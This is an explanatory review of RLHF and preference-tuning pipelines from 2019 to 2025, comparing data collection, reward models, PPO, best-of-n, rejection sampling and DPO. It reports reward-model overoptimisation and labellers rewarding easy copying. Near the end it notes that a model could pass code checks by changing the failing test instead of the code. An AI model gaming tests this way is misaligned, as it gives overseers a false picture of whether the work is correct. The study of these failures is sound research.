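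| Stiennon and colleagues | SFT on summaries by Reddit users | 64,832 pairs from people, SFT models, best-of-n and PPO | PPO | Strength of the KL penalty, model size, amount of reward-model data |
| Nakano and colleagues | 6,209 demonstrations of browsing | 21,548 pairs from assorted models | PPO or best-of-n | Optimiser, amount of data, model size |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts, mostly of SFT outputs | PPO with a pretraining term | Pretraining term, source of the SFT data |
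| Bai and colleagues | Prompts that crowdworkers wrote in conversation | Pairs in three tranches, from successive models | PPO | Harmlessness data, source of the responses |

### Online and offline labels in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For their two style tasks, they first trained it on a collection of books. Labellers then read a passage and picked the continuation that was happiest, or most vividly descriptive. Labellers preferred text from the model tuned on 5,000 labels to the original model's text 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Quadrupling the number of labels hardly helped, since labellers preferred the model tuned on 20,000 labels to the one tuned on 5,000 only 52% of the time for happiness and 53% for description.

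For summarising Reddit posts and news articles, the researchers compared online with offline data collection, using 60,000 labels in each condition. The paper's introduction reports a 71% preference for online collection on Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64%, and 65% for news articles. Even these smaller leads are uncertain. In the same evaluations, labellers preferred a Reddit model trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases. There is no obvious reason why extra labels should make a model worse, but differences between training runs could produce a gap of that size.

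Online collection was also hard to run. Labelling, reward-model training and PPO depended on one another, so a bug in any of them stopped the whole process. By the time the team identified a careless labeller, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. The researchers concluded that future projects should collect labels in batches, keep the reward model fixed while PPO runs, and then collect the next batch on samples from the improved policy.

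### Copying that labellers rewarded

The summarisation models learned to copy from the source text. The one trained online with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It copied selectively, almost never including the greeting at the start of a post. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to its summaries 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

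One explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, and did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. For a model that had only SFT on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that accuracy could explain why labellers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, because copying is quick to check.

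In a further experiment, the researchers ran SFT on human-written summaries before applying PPO with 60,000 labels. This model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. It also scored highest of their trained models on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Labellers nevertheless preferred the model without SFT 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news. The two models therefore rank differently by ROUGE and by human preference, and the labellers were the same group whose labels had trained the reward model.

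The starting model mattered because PPO can reinforce only what the policy already writes. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied from the source text, and those summaries were usually accurate. The SFT model paraphrased more, and often mixed up names or joined unrelated sentences. Starting PPO from the SFT model gave labellers less copied text to reward, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries from the resulting model were accurate.

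### Batches of comparisons from many policies

Stiennon and colleagues adopted the batched approach a year later and made several other changes. They used larger models (1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters) and began with SFT on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They also trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

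The researchers had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. Based on the paper's label counts, about 63% of the comparisons involved only human-written summaries and outputs of SFT models. In another 14%, at least one summary came from best-of-n sampling and neither came from PPO. In the remaining 23%, at least one summary came from a PPO policy, and more than half of those comparisons paired two summaries from the same PPO policy.

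Pairs from a PPO policy show how people judge the kind of text that optimisation produces, but they are harder to label consistently. Labellers agreed with each other about 71% of the time on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model and 60% of the time on pairs from the PPO model of the same size, though the second figure has a standard error of six points. The reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%. Stiennon and colleagues did not train reward models on different mixtures of the same size, so their results cannot show how best to divide a labelling budget between SFT and PPO pairs.

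Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. Part of the improvement came from the PPO models writing longer summaries within the same length limit. After a statistical correction for length, the larger PPO model's preference rate fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%.

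This result shows the benefit of adding comparisons and PPO to a fixed set of demonstrations, but not whether comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than better demonstrations. The researchers did not spend the same time on collecting better demonstrations because they considered that test too expensive. Their comparisons had taken thousands of hours of labelling, and PPO training of the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

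The researchers varied how hard PPO optimised the reward by training policies with different KL penalties against an earlier reward model. They then asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers liked them less even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and at the extreme its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

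They also tried best-of-n as an alternative to PPO. When policies from the two methods had the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, according to a remark in the appendix that gives no figures. PPO had moved further from the SFT model to get there. For best-of-n, the distance follows from a formula:

KL( best-of-n ‖ SFT ) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives about 3.2 nats (KL divergence in natural-log units) when n is 64 and 5.2 when n is 512. The final PPO policies were 18 nats from the SFT model at the smaller model size and 14 at the larger. Best-of-n would need around 180 million samples per prompt to reach 18 nats, so at any practical n it stays close to the SFT model. This limits how far best-of-n can exploit the reward model's errors. It also limits how far best-of-n can improve on the SFT model, since it can return only responses that the SFT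 model has written.

### WebGPT's comparison of PPO and best-of-n

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question and the current page and issued a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer citing the passages it had quoted. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

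Demonstrations were necessary here because a pretrained model cannot use the browser's commands without being taught them. Contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations at about 15 minutes each, or about 1,550 hours in total. They also made 21,548 comparisons at about 10 minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours. To make the work less subjective, the researchers asked contractors to judge whether the cited sources or common knowledge supported each claim, without doing their own research. Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The five most active contractors supplied about half of all the data, so the reward model was trained largely on the judgements of a few people.

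The choice of answers to compare was again unplanned. To train the reward model, the researchers reused the many comparisons they had collected to evaluate models and tune settings. The answers came from models of several sizes and training methods. Most came from models of the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and most came from SFT models, with or without best-of-n.

Unlike the earlier summarisation projects, WebGPT used human judges to compare optimisers directly, applying PPO and best-of-64 to the same SFT model with the same reward model. Labellers preferred the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time, and the best-of-64 answers to the SFT model's 68% of the time. These rates correspond to Bradley–Terry score differences of about 0.32 and 0.75, so PPO achieved less than half the improvement of best-of-64. Applying best-of-n to the PPO model gave little benefit over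 applying it to the SFT model.

The team therefore left PPO out of its main systems. The best of these was the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64. Labellers preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. To compare its answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers, the researchers removed the citations and gave new contractors much simpler instructions. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time.

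Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the two optimisers:

- Best-of-64 uses far more computation on each question, since the model browses and answers 64 times.
- Web searches are unpredictable. With many attempts, the system can visit more sites and judge afterwards which visits were useful.
- The reward model trained mainly on answers from SFT models and best-of-n, so it may have been more reliable on best-of-n's answers than on PPO's.
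- PPO has settings to tune, and best-of-n does not.

They also explain why combining PPO with best-of-n might fail. Both optimise the same reward model, so they can exploit the same errors. PPO also makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from.

The measured benefit of PPO also depended on how well the SFT baseline was tuned, even with the same data. Careful tuning of the SFT model's training time and sampling temperature closed much of the gap that the researchers had first seen between SFT and PPO.

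### Why the result does not favour rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Nakano and colleagues call best-of-n "rejection sampling", but they did not test rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on selected answers and then has it answer once. Their result therefore doesn't show that this method beats PPO. WebGPT compared a single answer from the PPO model with the best of 64 answers from another model. A fair test of rejection-sampling fine-tuning would compare one answer from each model.

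Fine-tuning might also fail to preserve much of the advantage of best-of-n. Suppose a search finds a good source half the time, and nothing in the question indicates which searches will succeed. At least one of 64 attempts will almost certainly find a good source, and the reward model can select the resulting answer. A model trained on the selected attempts would learn to run searches no more likely to succeed than its old ones, so its single attempt would still fail half the time. Fine-tuning could improve what the model controls, such as how it words a search or uses a source. WebGPT's figures do not show how much of the benefit came from what the model controls and how much from having many tries.

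A separate problem is that the test's fixed reward model can suit one optimiser better than the other, depending on its training data. By the formula above, best-of-64 stays within about 3.2 nats of the SFT model, while the researchers stopped PPO for the largest model at about 12 nats. PPO therefore relied on the reward model's scores for text less like its training data. A reward model trained on more answers from PPO policies might have guided PPO better.

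In this experiment, with this reward model and enough computation to sample 64 answers per question, best-of-n was a better choice than PPO. When the model could answer only once, PPO still improved somewhat on SFT alone.

### Customer prompts and rankings in InstructGPT

InstructGPT's main change was in the initial data. The earlier projects had each covered at most a few narrow tasks, whereas Ouyang and colleagues drew mainly on the varied requests of OpenAI's customers. They removed near-duplicates and used at most 200 prompts from any one user. About 46% of the prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and another 12% were open questions. Classification made up less than 4%, although it was common in academic datasets of the time.

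Besides the prompts with demonstrations, there were about 33,000 prompts with ranked responses for training the reward model and about 31,000 without human labels for PPO. If each ranking covered four to nine responses, the 33,000 prompts would yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Even the lower figure is three times the size of the summarisation dataset. But these pairs carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons, because one person's reading of a prompt affects every pair in the ranking.

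In the best-known result, labellers preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. GPT-3 had not been trained on demonstrations or comparisons, so these figures measure the effect of the whole pipeline. InstructGPT's 73% preference rate against the SFT model better measures the combined contribution of the later stages, which are the comparisons, the reward model and PPO.

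Ouyang and colleagues tested the source of the SFT data more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred the FLAN and T0 models to InstructGPT's own SFT model only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively. The demonstrations used to train the SFT model were thus much more useful than the public data, at least on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The test prompts came from customers who were absent from the training data, but they were the same kind of requests as those in the demonstrations. The public data could easily do better on academic tasks.

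The other clean comparison is between PPO with and without a pretraining term in its objective. Without the term, PPO lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Adding it greatly reduced these drops and did not make labellers like the responses less. In the common form from the previous section, the term adds pretraining text with a fixed positive coefficient, as in SFT, while sampled responses keep their PPO coefficients.

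The InstructGPT researchers described the rest of the optimiser and their approach to exploration without testing alternatives. They did not replace PPO with best-of-n or compare rankings of SFT outputs with rankings of PPO outputs. Their results therefore show that comparisons drawn mostly from SFT models can be enough for a large improvement, but not whether more comparisons from later policies would have made it larger.

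### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Anthropic collected its comparisons in open-ended conversations, as its later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes. A crowdworker saw two responses from a model and labelled the better one. The company collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For harmlessness, workers "red-teamed" the model by writing prompts likely to draw out a harmful response, then judged which of two responses was less harmful.

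Having crowdworkers write prompts for a deployed model links the initial data to exploration. Reddit posts stay the same whichever model summarises them, but a person trying to provoke a model can adapt to its weaknesses. Deploying a new model may therefore change both the prompts crowdworkers write and the responses they compare.

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in three tranches, starting with a base tranche. For the second, workers compared responses selected by best-of-n sampling with a reward model. For the third, the online tranche, they compared responses from policies trained with PPO. The team retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week on the new labels, a procedure they call "iterated online" training. This procedure is closer to Stiennon and colleagues' batches than to the continuous collection of 2019, because each policy stayed in use long enough to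 gather a substantial set of labels.

Bai and colleagues report that the weekly cycle efficiently improved both their datasets and their models. In such a cycle, the number of labels, the quality of the responses and the prompts can all change together. A comparison must hold the number of labels and the training settings fixed to attribute an improvement to fresher responses alone. The optimiser is easier to rule out, since they trained the policies with PPO throughout.

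The team also trained some policies on helpfulness comparisons alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Constitutional AI* reports that adding the harmlessness data made the model significantly more harmless. The general training method was the same, so the difference comes from the comparisons.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that preference tuning improved results on almost all their language benchmarks, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had needed a pretraining term to limit drops in benchmark performance. The two projects used different base models, prompts, labels and benchmarks, so the contrast does not show that Anthropic's data or settings prevented such drops.

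Their most general finding is that, during PPO training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. A policy that gained one point of reward at 4 nats would need about 16 nats to gain two points and 36 to gain three. Each extra point therefore takes the policy further into text that it rarely wrote before, where the reward model was trained on fewer comparisons. The reward here is the reward model's score, which in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment kept rising after labellers had begun to prefer the less optimised summaries.

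## Llama 2: rejection-sampling fine-tuning followed by PPO

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of dialogue models tuned over several rounds with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and, at the end, PPO. Meta trained its models on the answers selected by rejection sampling, which WebGPT's developers had not done when they compared PPO with best-of-64. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain how they think rejection-sampling fine-tuning and PPO differ.

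Meta changed this pipeline for Llama 3 in 2024, keeping rejection sampling but replacing PPO with DPO, according to Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. The Llama 2 paper is still one of the fuller accounts of rejection sampling, which Manning's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* describes as among the most widely used and least documented methods in preference tuning.

### Moving the budget from demonstrations to comparisons

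Meta began SFT with public instruction data but found that much of the third-party data lacked the quality and variety it wanted for dialogue. It set aside millions of examples and paid annotators to write new ones, stopping at 27,540. Touvron and colleagues say the change improved results notably but give no figures. Their claim is easier to believe because Ouyang and colleagues had already measured a similar advantage for their own demonstrations over public data.

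The team then compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the SFT model and found that the model's answers were often as good. Thomas Scialom, who led the tuning of Llama 2, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that he had planned to buy another 100,000 demonstrations and only "a bit" of preference data, but changed his mind after a few weeks because the model was usually writing better answers than the annotators. He argues that a model trained to imitate people also learns their bad answers and cannot exceed their best ones, whereas people can judge answers that are better than any they could write.

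The check on 180 examples suggests only that more demonstrations from the same annotators would have added little. Better writers might still have helped, and Meta found that the choice of vendor markedly affected the resulting model.

Most of the effort went into comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta preferred pairs to longer rankings because the same labelling effort covered more prompts. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, about 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, and about 80% of the total came in the second half. Lambert's estimates of the cost at market rates range from $8 million to $25 million (*Llama 2*, Interconnects, 2023).

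Another 1.5 million comparisons came from open datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Meta used them to train its first reward models before its own labels arrived, and kept them in the mixture because they did no visible harm. In an answer that a reader posted on Hugging Face's page for *Llama 2*, Louis Martin, one of the paper's lead authors, attributed most of the gains to the data Meta had collected, though he gave no measurements. He said this was probably because the data matched what the model was producing.

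### Two reward models and a margin

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be helpful but unsafe, and the team thought a single score would conflate the two. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the safety model picked the preferred response only 56.2% of the time, against 63.2% for the helpfulness model. On the safety comparisons, the safety model led by a much smaller margin, 64.5% to 62.8%. Meta published no results for a single reward model built for both goals, so the published results do not show how much the separation helped.

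Both reward models started from chat checkpoints so that they would encode the same knowledge as the policy. Otherwise, a reward model that lacked a fact might give a high score to a made-up claim stated confidently.

The four-point ratings also entered the loss. Meta subtracted a margin m from the score difference:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

In the larger of the two sets of margins that Meta tried, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest rating. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the loss without a margin is about 0.31. A rating of "significantly better" raises the loss to −log σ(−2), or about 2.13, and increases the size of its gradient with respect to the score difference from 0.27 to 0.88. Training therefore keeps pushing the two scores apart after the difference has grown large enough for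 the ordinary loss to have little effect.

Using the large margin instead of none raised accuracy slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on the "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% over all pairs. The paper doesn't estimate how much these figures vary between training runs. The margin also pushed scores towards both ends of the scale, which Touvron and colleagues say could be a problem for PPO because it uses the size of the reward as well as the ranking.

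### New pairs from the latest models

To get varied pairs, Meta sampled the two responses from different versions of the model and at different temperatures. Like Bai and colleagues, it collected comparisons on the latest models' outputs before each new round of tuning, to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's newest text.

As the models improved, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The helpfulness reward model's accuracy on such pairs was 54.7%, close to chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, near-even pairs carry the most information only when the responses differ in something the reward model can use, and many of these pairs may have lacked such a difference.

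Meta also had annotators start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, and their conversations were longer in later batches. Late batches therefore differed from early ones in size, difficulty, annotator experience and which models had written the responses.

Touvron and colleagues studied how temperature affected the step in which they drew many responses per prompt for the reward model to score. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.25 changes them to about 0.85 and 0.15. For an RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat, the best of 10 to 100 samples scored highest at a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3. The best temperature changed during tuning, so the researchers recommend readjusting it along the way when compute is limited.

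A likely reason is that tuning makes a model's answers more alike, and a higher temperature restores some of the variety that selection needs. This effect differed between creative and factual prompts. The team tested ten of each, drawing 25 samples per prompt at each temperature. Higher temperatures still made the tuned models' poems more varied, but as tuning continued, the models increasingly gave the same answer to a factual question. Using one temperature for all prompts therefore leads to much wider exploration on some than on others. The range of 1.2 to 1.3 also rests on the reward model's scores. Unusual text may score well because it is good or because the reward model misjudges it, and the team did not ask people to judge which was the case.

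### Breadth and depth

Meta calls its successive models RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning up to V4, and after that it ran PPO on the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again.

Touvron and colleagues distinguish rejection sampling from PPO by breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of responses drawn for each prompt, which is K in rejection sampling and one in PPO. Depth comes from updating the policy between batches, as PPO does. In each round of rejection sampling, according to Martin's answers on the Hugging Face page, Meta sampled on the whole prompt set from one checkpoint and fine-tuned only once on the best responses, so the policy did not change during sampling.

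Suppose a good answer needs a clear structure and a correct figure, and the model independently produces each in one sample out of 20. With 20 samples, the chance that at least one has a clear structure is about 64%, but the chance that at least one has both is only about 5%. A round of rejection sampling will therefore mostly find answers with one of the two improvements. Fine-tuning makes these answers more common, but the combination becomes easier to find only in the next round. PPO can build on the first improvement within a single run, because an update that makes clear structure more likely affects the next batch.

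Repeating rejection sampling narrows its difference from PPO, because the second round starts from the model trained in the first, which gives the method some depth. *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* likewise says that Meta's repeated updates made the fundamental differences between the two methods less pronounced.

Even over several rounds of rejection sampling, the policy that wrote the responses changed only a handful of times. Under PPO, which Meta ran for 200 to 400 iterations, it changed hundreds of times. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also discards the losing samples, however many rounds it runs, whereas PPO learns from low-scoring samples too.

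### The rhymes that V3 lost

Through V3, Meta trained each version only on samples from the one before. Most measures kept improving, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. The team noticed this by reading outputs and did not measure it. From then on, it added the highest-scoring samples from all earlier rounds to the training set. Touvron and colleagues say this improved performance considerably and dealt with the problem, but they give no figures.

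The Llama 2 paper does not explain why the model got worse at rhyming. The selection step may be the cause. If the reward model gives rhyme little weight, a poem that doesn't rhyme can score highest for other reasons, and the next model then trains on it. Any loss in one round carries over into the samples for the next. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no KL penalty, but samples from earlier rounds may have limited drift instead by keeping examples of earlier skills in the data.

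Meta's accounts differ on which model each RLHF version started from, and this affects how a skill could be lost. The paper remarks that every new version began from the base model, while Martin describes fine-tuning the checkpoint that had produced the samples. If each version began from the base model, most of what it gained from the previous version would come through the selected samples, and a skill missing from them could disappear. If it began from the checkpoint, it would inherit the skill and then partly overwrite it. Adding old samples should help in either case, so that fix doesn't show which account is correct.

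### Samples from the 70B model

Llama 2-Chat models ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but Meta ran rejection sampling only with the largest. It fine-tuned the smaller models on the 70B model's selected responses, which the paper describes as distilling the large model's abilities into the smaller ones.

These responses are off-policy for a 7B model. They are the 70B model's highest-scoring samples, and may include answers that the 7B model would almost never produce. This could help, because the small model trains on better text than it could find by sampling from itself. It could also teach the small model to imitate answers that it lacks the knowledge to get right. Meta left the effect for future work and published no comparison with a small model trained on its own selected samples.

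In PPO, unlike in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, each model generated its own responses. A smaller model that went through both stages therefore changed its optimiser and its source of responses at the same time. Any gain from PPO at 7B could come from better updates or from the model training on its own responses for the first time.

### How Meta ran PPO

PPO used the safety reward model's score as its reward if annotators had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe content, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness reward model's score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses, so the prompt tags were an important second safeguard.

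Meta then rescaled the scores to a standard range and subtracted the KL penalty, with β at 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. These penalties are light. If rescaling gives the rewards a standard deviation of one, then at β = 0.005 a policy with a KL divergence of 20 nats from its starting point has only a tenth of a standard deviation subtracted from its reward. Meta also used early stopping, based on evaluations on held-out prompts.

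Each iteration used 512 responses, split into eight mini-batches with one gradient step each. The clipping range was 0.2. A full run of 200 to 400 iterations therefore used about 102,000 to 205,000 responses. Each iteration on the 70B model took around 330 seconds, so a run took roughly 18 to 37 hours. Meta had spread the model's weights over many machines, and fetching them for every token slowed generation about twentyfold, so the team gathered a full copy on each machine before generation began.

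Kevin Stone, another co-author, added on the Hugging Face page that PPO sampled at a temperature of 1, and that a couple of small experiments with other sampling settings had shown no gain. PPO's update assumes that the responses come from the policy being trained, so a developer cannot simply raise the temperature for variety as in rejection sampling. The same exchange shows that Meta reused its reward-model prompts for both methods, whereas InstructGPT's developers had kept the prompts for each stage separate. Reuse gave Meta far more prompts to train on, but the reward model may be more reliable on conversations it has already seen than on new ones.

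### Why the version curves cannot credit either method

Meta plotted each version's win rate against ChatGPT, and it rises from the SFT models to V5. The plot can't show how much of the early rise came from rejection sampling or how much of the late rise came from PPO, because later versions also had more comparisons and better reward models. In Meta's tests, reward-model accuracy was still rising with the amount of data when collection stopped, and Touvron and colleagues call that accuracy one of the most important proxies for the chat model's final quality. A pipeline that used the same optimiser throughout could have produced a similar curve.

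After V3, Meta also began to mix in samples from earlier rounds and introduced Ghost Attention, a fine-tuning technique that helps a model keep to an instruction, such as playing a character, over a long conversation.

The last step is the easiest to interpret, because the plot has points for V5 with and without PPO. Lambert, in Interconnects, reads PPO's contribution there as "a small nudge". But the plot compares PPO only with no further training. A fair test would compare it with another round of rejection sampling from the same checkpoint, using the same reward models and a similar amount of compute. Diminishing returns could also explain a small gain at the end, whichever method came last.

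### Win rates from three judges

The size of Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT depends on who judges. In the table, ChatGPT is the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 584 for helpfulness, 1,586 for safety | Above 50% on both from V3 onwards |
| GPT-4 | The same | Above 60% for the final version, a smaller lead than the reward models gave |
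| People, three per prompt | 4,173 for helpfulness | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses for the 70B model |

Excluding ties, people preferred Llama 2-Chat in about 52.6% of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score difference of 0.10. The 60% win rate with GPT-4 as the judge corresponds to 0.41, a lead about four times as large. With about 2,900 prompts left after excluding ties, the human result is only just distinguishable from an even split.

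The reward models are the least independent of the three judges, because Meta had tuned the policy to raise their scores. Meta compared the scores with annotators' ratings of answers on a seven-point scale and found that they rose together. A separate reward model trained on open data also showed no sign of overoptimisation. These checks support using the scores to choose between versions of the model, but the scores are still biased in a comparison with ChatGPT, which was not tuned to raise them.

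GPT-4 had no such connection, but on Meta's helpfulness comparisons it picked the response that annotators preferred only 58.6% of the time. Model judges may also favour long answers, which Interconnects' *RLHF progress* describes as a common suspicion about such evaluations. Part of the gap between the model and human results could instead come from the prompts, since people judged a different set with no coding or reasoning questions. The human judges also agreed with each other only modestly, and least in close contests such as this one.

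In each round of annotation, Meta drew one response from the old model and one from the new, so the human labels also gave a win rate between the two without extra labelling. Scialom told Latent Space that this was a great way to compare models. The Llama 2 paper mentions the method but does not report the win rates.

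## Developers' reports since 2024: DPO and model-generated comparisons

Meta used PPO in the last stage of tuning Llama 2 in 2023. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta then switched to DPO but still had people compare the responses. NVIDIA also used DPO for a model with 340 billion parameters, but models generated over 98% of the tuning data, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024).

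The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published two pipelines with their data and code. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later pipeline for base models that the institute trained itself.

| Pipeline | Initial data | Responses compared | Source of labels | Optimiser |
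|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Annotators' prompts, synthetic data, few human-written answers | Pairs from two recent models, some with an edited third response | People | SFT, then DPO, in six rounds |
| Nemotron-4 340B | About 20,000 human-annotated examples, the rest synthetic | Samples from several intermediate models or from the best one | Answer checks, a model judge, later a reward model | SFT, DPO on 160,000 pairs, three rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation on 300,000 |
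| Tülu 3 | 939,344 prompts for SFT, from public and synthetic sets | Samples from a pool of models and from the SFT model | GPT-4o | SFT, DPO on 271,409 pairs (8B) or 334,302 (70B), PPO on verifiable rewards |
| Olmo 3 Think | Synthetic examples with long reasoning | Pairs built for contrast | The contrast itself | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |

### People, reward models and judges as labellers

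For Llama 3, annotators held conversations with Meta's models and compared two responses from different models at each turn. They rated the preference at one of four strengths, as annotators had for Llama 2. Some then edited the better response, or prompted the model to improve it, and the edited version ranked above both the chosen and the rejected response. Editing is a form of exploration that sampling can't replace, because a person can add something that none of the models would have written. About 82% of the comparisons concerned general English conversation.

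Meta trained only on pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "significantly better" or "better". Llama 2's reward model had been barely more accurate than chance on the closest pairs. Meta also removed the margin from the reward model's loss because the margin helped less as the data grew.

NVIDIA used far fewer human-annotated examples, about 10,000 for SFT and 10,000 from its HelpSteer2 set for the reward model and preference tuning. The reward model predicts five ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and combines them in a weighted sum. Because it learns the ratings themselves, its scores have a fixed scale, which Bradley–Terry scores lack.

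NVIDIA then labelled its synthetic comparisons in three ways. If a mathematics problem had a known answer, or a program could check a formatting instruction, NVIDIA used a correct response as the chosen one and an incorrect response as the rejected one. For other prompts, it first used a language model as judge, presenting each pair in both orders and keeping the pair only if the verdicts agreed. It later replaced this judge with the reward model.

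The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* supports that switch with results on the hardest chat pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known labels. The reward model was right 87% of the time and the model judge 54%, where guessing would give 50%. But the gap depends on the judge, since GPT-4o scored about 70% on the same pairs. These figures measure only the accuracy of the labels, not how much a policy improves when it trains on them.

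Lambert and colleagues tested how the choice of judge affected the policy. In their pipeline, GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. For the test, five models labelled the same responses to 10,000 prompts, and the team trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels. The policies' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Five SFT runs of the 8B model that differed only in random seed ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. The ranking of the top judges could therefore easily be noise, and the team gave mostly practical reasons for choosing GPT-4o, such as cost and speed.

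### Rejection sampling as a way of making data

For most of Llama 2's rounds, Meta used rejection-sampling fine-tuning as the only optimiser. For Llama 3, it used sampling and selection to produce part of the SFT data. For each prompt from its annotators, Meta drew 10 to 30 responses, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round, and kept the one its reward model scored highest. It combined these responses with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-written data for SFT, then trained the model further with DPO on the human comparisons.

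Human comparisons therefore influenced the policy both through the reward model, which selected the responses used for SFT, and directly, as pairs in DPO. Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from all rounds but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, so that the pairs would resemble the current policy's outputs.

The SFT stage started from a pretrained checkpoint rather than the previous chat model. Rejection sampling therefore served to train a fresh copy of the base model on a tuned model's responses, and DPO then trained it further on the newest comparisons.

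In Meta's early coding experiments for Llama 3, the 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger model, but the 405B model did not improve when trained on data it had generated itself, and sometimes got worse. Llama 2's developers had left open whether small models benefit from a large model's responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that they do, at least for code, but gives no figures.

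Meta dealt with the 405B model's problem by running the code. The model wrote a solution and unit tests, which were checked for errors with a parser, a style checker and the tests themselves. If a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. The training set of about one million conversations included only those that ended with every check passing. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. Execution gave the model information that its own samples did not contain. The check was imperfect because the model could respond to a failed test by changing the test instead of the code.

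Meta used earlier Llama 3 models to judge coding responses for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter removed so many of the hard prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Selecting the best responses across a whole dataset can also remove too many hard prompts.

Sampling temperature also depended on the purpose. For Llama 2, Meta had found that temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest reward-model scores. For Llama 3's non-English responses, it first varied the temperature between 0.2 and 1, then settled on 0.6 because higher values made the model switch languages mid-answer.

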